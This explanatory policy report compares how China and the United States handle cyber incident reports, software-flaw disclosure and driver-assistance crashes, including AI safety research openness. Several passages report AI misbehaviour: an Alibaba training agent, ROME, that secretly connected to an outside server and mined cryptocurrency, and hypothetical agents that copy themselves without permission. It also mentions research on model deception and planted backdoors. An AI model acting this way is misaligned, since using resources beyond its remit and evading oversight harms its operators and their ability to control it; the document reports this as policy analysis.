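The first report covers what happened, the harm so far, the likely cause and any leads on an attacker. If the operator cannot establish the cause in time, it can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, it must submit a full account of the causes, the damage, who was responsible and what it learned. Individuals and outside organisations can also report incidents by hotline, website, email, fax or WeChat.

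Incidents fall into four grades. In translation, the rules appear to require reports only for the top three. *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes them as covering every grade, so a cautious company may well report all incidents. An incident reaches the third-highest grade if, for example, it leaks the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

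China's cyber incident reporting rules grade some incidents partly by how widely forbidden speech spreads. According to Mondaq's *China's new cyber incident reporting rules*, an incident gets the top grade if it affects a provincial government system or a major state news site and leads to 100,000 reposts of "illegal or harmful information" on social platforms. A leak of personal data has to affect 100 million people to get the same grade.

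The rules were not written for AI, and they cover only some AI failures. To qualify, an incident must harm a network, an information system, or its data and applications, and also have a negative effect on the country, society or economy. The cause can be a software defect as well as an attack. If an AI agent deleted a company's customer records and the loss passed 5 million yuan, the company would have to report it. If a chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, the rules would probably not apply, because no network would be damaged. The rules also don't cover near misses, though separate regulations require companies to report, within 24 hours, some security flaws that threaten national security or the public interest.

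The rules seem well designed to stop officials from hiding bad news from their superiors, the kind of concealment that let the famine and the HIV epidemic Drexel and Kelley describe grow so large. A provincial office must pass on a report of a grave incident within one hour, and both the office and the people responsible are accountable if it doesn't. Operators face heavier penalties if they cause serious harm by reporting late, leaving out facts or lying, and may get lighter penalties or none if they took proper precautions and reported on time.

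But the CAC both collects the reports and punishes the companies that send them. Wei and Heim's review of safety-critical industries found that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are less willing to describe their mistakes. The promise of leniency reduces this problem, but a company that isn't sure whether its incident passes a threshold still has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

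### What the public learns from the reports

The reporting rules do not require the CAC to publish the reports, summaries or yearly totals. The Cybersecurity Law requires officials to promptly release warnings "relevant to the public" when an incident occurs, and requires companies to tell users about security flaws in their products and leaks of users' personal data. The CAC is also supposed to encourage the sharing of security information with research institutions, among others, to protect critical infrastructure. Users may therefore learn that a product is unsafe, but officials decide what counts as relevant to the public, and outsiders cannot check how many incidents they left out.

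The CAC official told reporters that mandatory incident reporting is normal international practice, citing the United States, the European Union, Australia and India. The comparison is fair, and these systems often keep individual reports confidential too. China differs in how freely everyone else can speak. Under Articles 28 and 65 of the law, in CSET's translation, anyone who tests security or publishes information about vulnerabilities, attacks or intrusions must follow national regulations. Violators can be fined up to 1 million yuan in serious cases, and more if the consequences are severe, and officials can close their websites or revoke their business licences. China also requires companies to tell the state about software flaws early. The law requires officials to keep whistleblowers' identities secret, but only protects those who report to the authorities.

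The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, computing power and training data, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision. It does not require anyone to report AI incidents. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, concluded that the clause added no new legal requirements. The law's higher fines may matter more, because the articles they enforce include the duty to report incidents. The maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), ten times the old one, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

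China has had one reporting duty specific to AI since August 2023, when its rules on generative AI took effect. According to Wei and Heim, providers must give users a way to report problems and must report any "illegal content" to the government. The duty depends on the content of a model's output, so it would apply to a forbidden joke about a leader but might not apply to an agent that copied itself to another server without permission.

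Standards may eventually fill the gap. Concordia AI's newsletter also describes official guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but these mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly. In an interview quoted in the ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said that regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

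### What Chinese researchers publish

Research is much more open than incident reporting. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and named 11 groups that had written a substantial share of them. The papers' subjects included the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". The count is more than two years old and does not measure quality, but that many papers would be unlikely if the state forbade discussion of catastrophic risk.

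Later work deals more directly with the failures that worry researchers elsewhere. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* lists papers on AI deception, and issue 23 reports an attempt to quantify the risk that AI agents copy themselves. In July 2026, Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and announced that several models had crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI, 2026, list of posts). President Xi attended the conference for the first time that year. Publicising an alarming result there suggests that the subject is not entirely taboo.

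State bodies also publish unwelcome findings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested AI coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of human control over highly advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. It published its reasons, so others can dispute them.

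Chinese companies disclose some of their own safety work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI developers, published an account of its red-teaming, its content filters and its methods for aligning models with what people want. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper from late 2025 with many authors at Alibaba, reports that an agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside server during training and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to do either.

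The ROME paper is the best single piece of evidence that China has no general ban on admitting AI failures. In it, a large Chinese company described its own agent breaking the rules, in enough detail for other laboratories to look for the same behaviour. However, the episode caused no known public harm and embarrassed no official, and it appeared as a short passage in a long paper about how to train agents. It therefore doesn't show whether a more serious incident, such as an agent breaking into a bank, would have been disclosed.

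None of this research is strictly independent, since the government could silence anyone who does it. Researchers also have close ties to officials. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the leaders of a group that held its first meeting in March 2026. The group's chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, a leading research institute. Its vice-chairs include people from a police ministry institute and from CNCERT, the emergency centre that receives the incident reports through its website and by email. The group could give the country's best safety researchers real incident data, but its members would know who would be displeased if they published it.

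### Travel limits and review before publication

In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal information about China's progress, or that American authorities might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. *The Information* then reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both stories relied on unnamed sources, and neither described the restrictions as a way to hide safety problems.

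The limits do not stop all contact. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the AI summit in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also covers the launch. In 2026, the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and other foreign experts joined Zhou in Shanghai for a forum on the safety of frontier models and agents.

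These are formal events, though, and engineers share much of what they know about near misses privately with colleagues, not in papers or conference talks. A researcher who has to brief officials on every conversation with foreigners will probably be more careful about what she says. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of conversations that don't take place.

There is even less evidence about review before publication. In 2020 Chinese authorities required central approval for papers on the origin of COVID-19, so they are able to impose such a rule on a sensitive subject. No comparable rule for AI safety papers has become public. Laboratories may have their own informal checks, and researchers may avoid some subjects without being told to. Scholars have proposed a draft Chinese AI law that would add protection for whistleblowers, according to issue 20 of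 Concordia AI's newsletter. But judging by its legislative plans, the government was in no hurry as of mid-2025 to pass a general AI law.

### "AI safety" as political control

The most sceptical reading comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) argues that "AI safety" in China means protecting the state from its citizens rather than citizens from AI. On this view, growing official interest in AI safety means more censorship.

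A 2025 Chinese national standard for generative AI services sets out 31 categories of risk and requires providers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering all of them. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, such as those that breach "core socialist values", and fewer than 5% of the harmless ones. A companion set of test questions, from Fudan University and a state standards institute, classes as violations a question about how to plan a peaceful demonstration and another about how citizens can criticise government policy without breaking the law.

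ASPI also tested whether the rules affect models' behavior. It showed Chinese and American models photographs of subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and asked them to explain the likely context. The Chinese models refused more often or left out sensitive details, even when an American provider hosted them, which suggests that some of the censorship is built into the models. OpenAI's ChatGPT also moderated its answers, but the overall difference between the Chinese and American models was clear.

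This evidence establishes that political control is a large part of what Chinese regulators mean by AI safety, but not that it is all they mean. The standard also covers privacy, discrimination and commercial violations. More importantly, it governs what public chatbots say, so one would expect it to be mostly about speech. It would not tell us much about a laboratory's research on deceptive models. The report's funder, the Human Rights Foundation, campaigns against authoritarian governments. That is no reason to reject the test results, but it may help explain why the report focuses on censorship and contains little about technical safety research.

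The opposite reading relies heavily on Concordia AI, which has reasons to be tactful because it works in Beijing and brings officials, companies and foreign experts together. Yet it regularly reports facts that don't flatter the government. For example, it noted that China's first national standards on AI security concentrated on current harms and neglected emerging frontier risks. This is consistent with part of ASPI's case. Chinese chatbots have to meet exact numerical targets for refusing political questions, but if Zhang is right, frontier developers have no duty to test regularly for dangerous abilities.

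Official warnings about AI agents are harder to reconcile with ASPI's account. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report in which a major standards body set out 11 threats from AI agents and proposed eight new standards. The report followed a series of warnings about products such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can operate a user's computer. In this case the state warned users about risks such as deleted files and leaked passwords, which affect people whatever their politics.

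### Which risks people can discuss

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different subjects. Chinese researchers and officials can discuss some AI risks without anyone in power having to admit a mistake. Researchers can write about what AI might do in future, including deceiving people, copying itself or escaping human control. They can also test models and publish poor results. Officials can warn about a whole class of product, and they may find this easiest when the product is foreign, like OpenClaw, which an Austrian programmer wrote.

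It is less clear how freely people can discuss a specific failure at a Chinese company. The ROME paper shows that a company can describe one when it chooses to. An outsider who found the same fault would have to consider the regulations on publishing security information, and a journalist would have to consider the censors. Victims can complain to the authorities, but their online posts stay up only if the platform allows it. These constraints leave a serious gap in safety research, because papers about possible failures don't show how often real ones occur.

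Information about the state's own use of AI is probably the most closely guarded. If a police AI system led to wrongful arrests during a protest, a study of the error would also have to discuss the police and the protest, and existing rules restrict both subjects. The same applies to AI that censors the internet or advises judges. These restrictions would hide AI failures even though they were not made with such failures in mind.

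Access to information about AI risks in China also matters to foreign users of Chinese models. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, reports that Chinese models accounted for over half of the text that AI models processed worldwide in February 2026, the first month they had done so. China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance supports countries sharing information about threats, but Wang notes that it does not address the public's access to information. A foreign government might therefore learn of a fault in a Chinese model through official channels, if Beijing chose to disclose it. A hospital or small software company using the same model abroad would have to find the fault itself or wait for one of the two governments to tell it.

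## China's rule that software flaws go to the state first

Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or network equipment there to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days, usually before anyone has fixed them. The rules also restrict who else can learn of a flaw before it is fixed. They took effect four years before the duty to report cybersecurity incidents, so researchers have had time to measure some of their effects.

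### Who must report a flaw

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021, jointly with the police ministry and the CAC. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, includes a machine translation of the full text.

Article 7 puts the main duty on "network product providers". A provider that learns of a flaw in its product must verify it immediately and, if the flaw is in another supplier's component, tell that supplier. Within two days it must send the ministry the product's name, model and version, and describe how the flaw works and the type and extent of harm it could cause. It must also arrange a repair and warn users who might be affected. A provider that fails to fix or report a flaw risks a fine of up to 500,000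 yuan (about $70,000), according to the law firm Garrigues.

Researchers who find flaws in other people's products have no such duty; the regulations only encourage them to tell the manufacturer and several state databases. English-language accounts often get this wrong. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that researchers, as well as companies, must submit every flaw they discover, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. The difference is smaller in practice, because once a researcher tells a manufacturer that does business in China about a flaw, that company has two days to report it to the state. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council report, concludes that the state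 collects nearly all the flaws discovered in the country.

The regulations don't specify who counts as a provider, how they apply to multinational companies with offices in China, or how serious a flaw has to be for the rules to cover it. Scott and colleagues suggest that the vagueness may be deliberate, since it lets officials enforce the rules when it suits them.

### What finders can publish or send abroad

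Article 9 bans publishing a flaw before the provider has a fix. Finders who think the public needs to know sooner must consult the provider and report to the industry and police ministries, which assess the case and publish the information themselves. Finders must not exaggerate a flaw's danger or release tools for exploiting it, and during major national events they need the police ministry's consent to publish anything. They also may not give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except product providers.

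Security researchers normally keep a flaw quiet until there is a patch, but outside China they usually set a deadline. Google's researchers give a manufacturer 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and then publish whether or not a patch exists. This puts pressure on slow manufacturers. The Chinese regulations set no date after which a finder may publish, so a manufacturer that never repairs its product can keep the flaw out of public view unless the ministries step in. In DigitalEurope's *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation* (2019), trade associations asked the industry ministry to bring an earlier draft into line with international disclosure standards.

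The ban on telling foreigners about flaws continues an older policy. From 2017 the police ministry stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to hacking contests abroad, where they had won large prizes for revealing flaws in common products. The head of Qihoo 360, a big Chinese security company, said that year that flaws were "important strategic resources" and should stay in China.

Schneier thought the 2021 rules would only block the trade in cyber weapons, because researchers could still tell foreign manufacturers. That exception matters because the manufacturer is the one who can repair the product. But the rules still bar researchers from telling other people abroad who could protect themselves without a repair. A foreign hospital could disconnect a faulty device if it knew of the danger, and a foreign government's emergency team could warn others to do so. Ordinary coordinated disclosure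 also delays telling them, though usually for a limited time.

### The path of one flaw

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese security firm finds a flaw in a foreign company's controller for factory machines on a Monday and emails the company the same day. Because the company sells the controller in China, it has to report the flaw to the industry ministry's database by Wednesday. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the database opened on the day the regulations took effect. The ministry does not publish the reports, but it must simultaneously pass each one to the police ministry's cybersecurity notification centre and to CNCERT, the emergency centre that also takes in incident reports. Three parts of the state may therefore know how to attack the controller before its manufacturer has a fix. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate that manufacturers took nine days to patch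 a reported flaw in 2018–2019.

CNCERT shares reports from its own database with partner organisations so that they can build them into cybersecurity services. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, so the engineer's discovery can reach the ministry without anyone breaking a rule. Other partners include a university centre in Shanghai that studies attack as well as defence, and a military contractor connected to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer.

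Cary and Del Rosso reconstructed this route from regulations and membership lists, without tracing an actual report. They could not confirm who can read which reports, because the industry ministry admits only Chinese nationals with Chinese telephone numbers to its database. They also note that early sharing has a legitimate use, since security companies that can see the reports can learn to detect attacks on a flaw before a patch exists. The American system does this less well.

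The Ministry of State Security also obtains software flaws through a channel that does not depend on the 2021 regulations. It runs a separate database, the CNNVD, whose 151 partner companies must submit a set number of flaws each year to keep their membership. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from these conditions that the companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The actual totals would equal these minimums only if every company met its quota exactly.

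### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

Log4j is a free software component that records what a program does. A flaw in it became public in December 2021, and by some estimates a tenth of the world's digital systems were vulnerable. Attackers could take full control of a machine, in some cases by typing a chat message in the video game Minecraft.

Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, had found the flaw and emailed the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November. He later warned the foundation that people were discussing the flaw on security forums. Apache released a patch on 6 December, according to SecurityWeek. The industry ministry learned of the flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended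 Alibaba Cloud from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats.

The ministry gave its reasons in a notice quoted by a Chinese business newspaper. In ZDNet's translation, the ministry complained that Alibaba Cloud "failed to report to the telecommunications authorities in a timely manner" and had not effectively supported the ministry's work on cyber threats. Reuters reported that the ministry would reassess the partnership after six months in light of the company's internal reforms. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how severe the flaw was and had not shared the information in time, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

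Press reports went further than the ministry did. The South China Morning Post reported that the ministry had disciplined the company for not telling the government *first*, but the quoted complaint is about lateness and does not object to Chen's having told Apache. Asia Financial inferred that Beijing wanted to strengthen its control over online infrastructure, which may be right. Some reports treated the suspension as the first enforcement of the new regulations. Scott and colleagues could not confirm this, and an anonymous source told them that the ministry had more likely relied on its contract with the company.

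The regulations would fit the case fairly well, though. Alibaba did not make Log4j, but its cloud products probably included such a common component, and Article 7 would then have required it to tell Apache and to report to the ministry within two days. Alibaba Cloud told Apache but had still not reported to the ministry when a third party did so, 13 days after the deadline.

The ministry's complaint has some merit, because an earlier warning would have given Chinese networks more time to prepare. But Chen's email to Apache led to a patch for users in China as well as abroad, and his employer lost official standing over how it handled the discovery. The suspension was a mild penalty, but it gives other companies a reason to prioritize reporting to the state, or to avoid looking for flaws in foreign software at all.

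### Reports to foreign companies before and after

Dark Reading's *China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers* (2021) reported that when the regulations came out, security and legal experts predicted they would discourage research. Scott and colleagues tested this prediction using the credits that companies give to outsiders who report flaws. They collected about 24,100 records from Microsoft, Apple, Red Hat, VMware and F5, and looked for a fall in Chinese credits at three dates: July 2020, when a draft law apparently first revealed the reporting duty; July 2021, when the government published the regulations; and September 2021, when they took effect.

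Credits to Chinese organisations did not change significantly at Apple or VMware, and F5 had never credited one. At Red Hat, Chinese credits had dropped in April 2017, long before the regulations, and had begun to recover by August 2020. Microsoft was the only company where they fell at one of the three dates, from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. A statistical model based on credits to the rest of the world predicted 549 Chinese credits at Microsoft over the following 20 months. The actual number was 213, which is 61% fewer, with a 95% interval of 37% to 86%.

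| Flaws credited by Microsoft | Before July 2020 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 | 691 | 11 |
| Tencent | 190 | 11 |
| Baidu | 30 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 5 |
| All Chinese companies | 1,090 | 230 |

Qihoo 360 accounts for most of the fall, and US trade restrictions explain it better than the Chinese rules do. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department put the company on a list of foreign firms subject to trade restrictions. For about five months afterwards, Microsoft published more flaws without naming an organisation, perhaps because it was working through Qihoo's earlier reports and preferred not to credit them. If Chinese law had frightened researchers in general, smaller companies should have cut back too, but credits outside the four companies in the table rose from about 154 before July 2020 to 200 after. The largest measured loss of Chinese reports to a foreign company therefore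 probably resulted from the US restrictions.

The study is a weak test of the regulations because its Microsoft data end within months of when they took effect. A company may also take months to publish a flaw, and some finders prefer to stay anonymous. The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in reporting, but a slow decline would not have shown up.

Some later evidence suggests a decline. CNCERT's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its own products to the industry ministry but getting back none that others had found in them, and that reports from China had fallen significantly. They infer that the ministry is not passing reports on to manufacturers. The evidence is thin, coming from one anonymous company and one database.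 CNCERT may have been waiting for patches before publishing, as the regulations require, but that would explain the missing flaws only if repairs were taking more than a year.

If the inference is right, the ministry is holding information on flaws that manufacturers don't know about and therefore can't fix. That would be much more harmful than a two-day reporting deadline.

### Whether state hackers use the reports

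A "zero-day" is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the manufacturer has a fix. According to Cary and Del Rosso, Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* described an increase in zero-days used by hacking groups based in China and called it a likely result of the regulations. They caution that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend. The increase could also come from better detection or from the groups' own research. Cary and Del Rosso do not identify any flaw that state hackers used after a company reported it to the ministry but before the patch came out, which would be stronger evidence.

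The evidence about the intelligence ministry's own database is older and better. In 2017 Recorded Future, an American company that analyses cyber threats, found statistical signs that the CNNVD was delaying publication of serious flaws, probably so that state hackers could use them. The database's past monthly reports then disappeared from its website. Cary and Del Rosso say the ministry wiped them after being caught. Companies and researchers who depended on the database had been getting late warnings and would have had trouble discovering the delay. This happened under a voluntary system, so it doesn't show how officials treat reports under the 2021 regulations, but it makes misuse of those reports more plausible.

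### Whether the rules cover AI models

The regulations are still in force, and Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, treats them as current. At least one official database, the CNNVD, now lists flaws in AI software, and the intelligence service that collects flaws uses it to warn the public about some of them. On 2 April 2026 the CNNVD issued a bulletin on a surge of AI-related flaws found over ten days in late March. Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) reports the bulletin and links it to official worries about the agent OpenClaw.

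An agent such as OpenClaw is largely ordinary software built around a model, so the regulations clearly cover a bug that leaks its users' passwords. It is less clear whether they cover a flaw in the model itself, such as a jailbreak or a hidden behaviour that someone planted in its training data. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that such weaknesses resemble vulnerabilities but do not meet the definition in CVE, the global catalogue of software flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the question. The Chinese regulations apply to "hardware and software" and do not use CVE's definition of a vulnerability or give their own. Chinese researchers publish papers on the weaknesses of AI models, so officials evidently do not treat every weakness as covered.

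If officials did apply the rules to models, the limits on publication would be a heavier burden than they are for ordinary software, because the ban ends only when the flaw is fixed, and model flaws are harder to fix. Researchers could be barred indefinitely from publishing a jailbreak that nobody can fix. A Chinese researcher who found one could still tell the model's developer, even a foreign developer, but not a foreign university or government testing institute, which might be the first to notice that other models had the same flaw.

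### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

Other governments also keep software flaws secret so that they can use them for spying or attack. The United States decides which flaws to keep through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which has had a public charter since November 2017. "Equities" means competing interests, such as an intelligence agency's interest in using a flaw to break into a foreign network and the interest of American hospitals and companies that the same flaw leaves exposed. Officials review the most severe flaws found by government agencies one by one, and decide whether to keep each for offensive use or disclose it to the manufacturer. Britain, Australia and Canada have published parts of similar procedures, according to Scott and colleagues.

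The biggest difference from China is how the government learns of flaws. The American process covers flaws that agencies find themselves, and no general law makes companies or researchers hand over theirs. Researchers in the United States can usually tell whomever they like about a flaw, but officials have sometimes tried to punish people for finding one. Missouri threatened legal action against a reporter who found that a state website was exposing thousands of Social Security numbers. The Justice Department announced only in 2022 that it would not charge researchers who act in good faith.

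The United States has published a procedure for weighing whether to disclose a software flaw or use it. China's regulations contain no such step and do not specify what agencies can do with a report before the patch comes out. But Scott and colleagues note that public documents do not explain well what happens to flaws the US government learns of through information-sharing forums. This matters more now that the government has set up GOLD EAGLE, which takes in reports of flaws under unpublished terms.

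The American practice can be worse for users in one respect. Under the Chinese rules, the manufacturer normally knows about the flaw because it has to report it, so the state's advantage lasts only until the patch. When an American agency keeps secret a flaw it found itself, the manufacturer may not know about it, and the flaw can go unpatched for years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was among those who criticised such stockpiling in 2017.

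Some American analysts want the government to acquire more software flaws. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, describes an Atlantic Council report suggesting that the United States needs a stronger supply of exploits to stay competitive. Cary and Del Rosso advise against copying China's reporting mandate, because the government could do little to defend private networks in the few days before a patch. They also warn that a shared national database of flaws and intrusions, like the one China's industry ministry already runs, would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services.

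## Crashes of driver-assistance systems in China and the United States

Driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate for a driver who still has to watch the road. Their failures are hard to hide because they often leave a wreck, witnesses and a police file, but China and the United States publish very different information about them. Chinese authorities have explained a few crashes in great detail but publish no regularly updated list. The US road-safety regulator publishes thousands of crash reports, many with the crash description blacked out.

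### The Tongling crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on, on an expressway near Tongling in Anhui province. Roadworks had diverted the traffic. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and three university students died. The SU7, an electric saloon, was the first car from Xiaomi, which had been best known for its phones.

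Xiaomi published its account on 1 April. According to Jiemian, a Chinese news site, the company said the car detected an obstacle, issued an alert and began to slow down. The driver then took over, braked further and steered, and hit the barrier at about 97 km/h. She had only seconds to react, which is perhaps the most useful fact in the account for other SU7 owners. But the account doesn't explain why the alert came so late, and an engineer would probably need the sensor recordings to find out. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* described the driving data Xiaomi released as partial.

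Xiaomi gave the police more information, handing over all its system and driving data the day after the crash, according to Caixin Global (2025), though Jiemian dates the handover a day later. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reports that the Tongling authorities set up a special investigation team. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, wrote on Weibo that many questions could not yet be answered, and the company promised to follow the investigation's findings and be fully transparent, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire*. On 11 April, the company was still waiting for those findings, according to CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi discloses logs after SU7's fatal crash that killed 3 students* (2025). No official report on the cause appears to have come out in the twenty months since the crash.

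People in China could discuss the crash publicly, even if censors deleted some posts about it. The state-run Global Times covered the crash and noted that it was getting wide attention on Weibo. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit, a victim's mother claimed on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that the doors had locked and trapped the occupants. Xiaomi said it could not verify whether the doors had worked. It is hard to tell who was responsible for a given deletion, because a platform may remove a post by its own choice, after a company complains or on official orders.

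The official explanation is therefore the most important thing missing from the public record. Police may have good reasons to withhold evidence during an investigation, such as a possible prosecution. But the longer they stay silent, the less other car makers can learn from the crash, even though the state has had the data since the first few days.

### Findings that did appear

In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a recall of about 117,000 standard-version SU7s, the version that crashed at Tongling, over a defect in the assisted-driving system, according to Caixin Global (2025). The recall notice said the system might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. Xiaomi corrected it with a software update. Owners learned that the system had a defect and that a fix existed, which is most of what they needed to know. It is not clear whether the Tongling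 investigation led to the recall.

Local authorities have published much more about a later crash. Early on 2 October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 with driver assistance on ran into the back of a heavy lorry in Jiangxi province, killing three people. Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (2026) summarises the report released in May 2026 by Ganzhou city's emergency management bureau. According to the report, the driver switched the system on at 3:59:34 and had both hands off the wheel from 4:00:00 to 4:00:13. The bureau blamed the distracted driver and the illegally stopped lorry. Other car makers can use a report like this to check how long their own systems would let a driver keep both hands off the wheel.

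Forensic findings have also embarrassed Xiaomi. Eleven days after the Jiangxi crash, a speeding SU7 Ultra hit another car in Chengdu and burned with its driver inside. Gasgoo's *Chengdu Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Accident Appraisal Results Released* reports that the findings, made public in February 2026, put the speed at impact at 167 km/h on a road with a limit of 80, and attributed the doors' failure to open to a loss of low-voltage power. City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026), citing Caixin, adds that the fire, not the impact, killed the driver. Nothing suggests that driver assistance caused this crash, but the mother in the Tongling case had raised the same danger of doors that would not open.

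In both of these later cases, the driver had clearly done something wrong. In the Chengdu case, police also suspected that he was drunk. A state television programme of June 2025, listed in OECD's *China's AI-Driven Vehicles Face Safety Scrutiny*, also blamed driver-assistance accidents on misuse. The Tongling crash raises the more awkward question of whether the system gave an ordinary driver enough time to react. Three crashes are far too few to establish that Chinese authorities publish findings when they can blame the driver and withhold them when they can't. The SU7 recall counts against that suspicion, because the regulator publicly blamed the software. A published crash report that put most of the blame on a driver-assistance system would be better evidence against it.

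### Advertising, updates and criticism

Chinese regulators changed the rules before they explained the fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash. Reuters, citing a transcript, reported that the industry ministry told car makers at a meeting on 16 April 2025 to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements. The ministry also told them not to change driver-assistance systems in cars already on the road by remote software update without official approval. By July regulators were finalising stricter safety rules, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

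The advertising rule gives buyers useful safety information, because marketing a car as "smart driving" encourages people to look away from the road. The drawback of the update rule is that approval can delay repairs as well as half-tested features. The rule should also give the ministry a record of what each company changed and when, which outside researchers would find just as useful. Neither measure required anyone to explain publicly what had gone wrong at Tongling.

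In July 2025 Dongchedi, a car-review platform, ran an independent test with the state broadcaster CCTV, putting dozens of cars through dangerous situations on a closed motorway. Tesla's cars did best, and many Chinese models failed most of the tests. An alliance of brands led by Huawei dismissed the exercise as a "so-called test" and declined to comment further. Companies could fairly question the method, since a small change in speed or distance can turn a pass into a crash. But CCTV's role in publicising poor results for Chinese cars suggests that officials had not banned all criticism of them.

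In September, the industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies announced a three-month campaign against online misconduct in the car industry. Its targets included false advertising and malicious attacks on car makers. Paid smears are a problem in a market with this many rival brands, and the campaign might have protected buyers from some of them. But an owner who posts a video of her car braking for no reason usually lacks the logs needed to check her claim, while the company has them. If the company calls her post malicious, she may take it down even if it is true. The state makes this pressure from companies much stronger when it offers to act against their critics. The number of accurate complaints that disappeared this way is unknown.

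### Which crashes American companies must report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, has required the manufacturers and operators named in its Standing General Order to report certain crashes. The order distinguishes driver assistance (Level 2) from automated driving (Levels 3 to 5), in which the system does all the driving, at least under some conditions. Robotaxis such as Waymo's are in the second group. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting thresholds.

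| Deadline | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | The same, or any vehicle towed away |
| The 15th of the following month | No report | Damage above $1,000, or less if the automated car crashed alone or struck something |

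A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system handed back control at the last moment. The Tongling crash would have qualified, although the driver had taken over. Companies must report even allegations they dispute. They can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

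NHTSA publishes the reports monthly in files that anyone can download. They list the make and model, the month of the crash, the type of road and what the car hit. NHTSA withholds exact dates and the last digits of the vehicle identification number to protect privacy.

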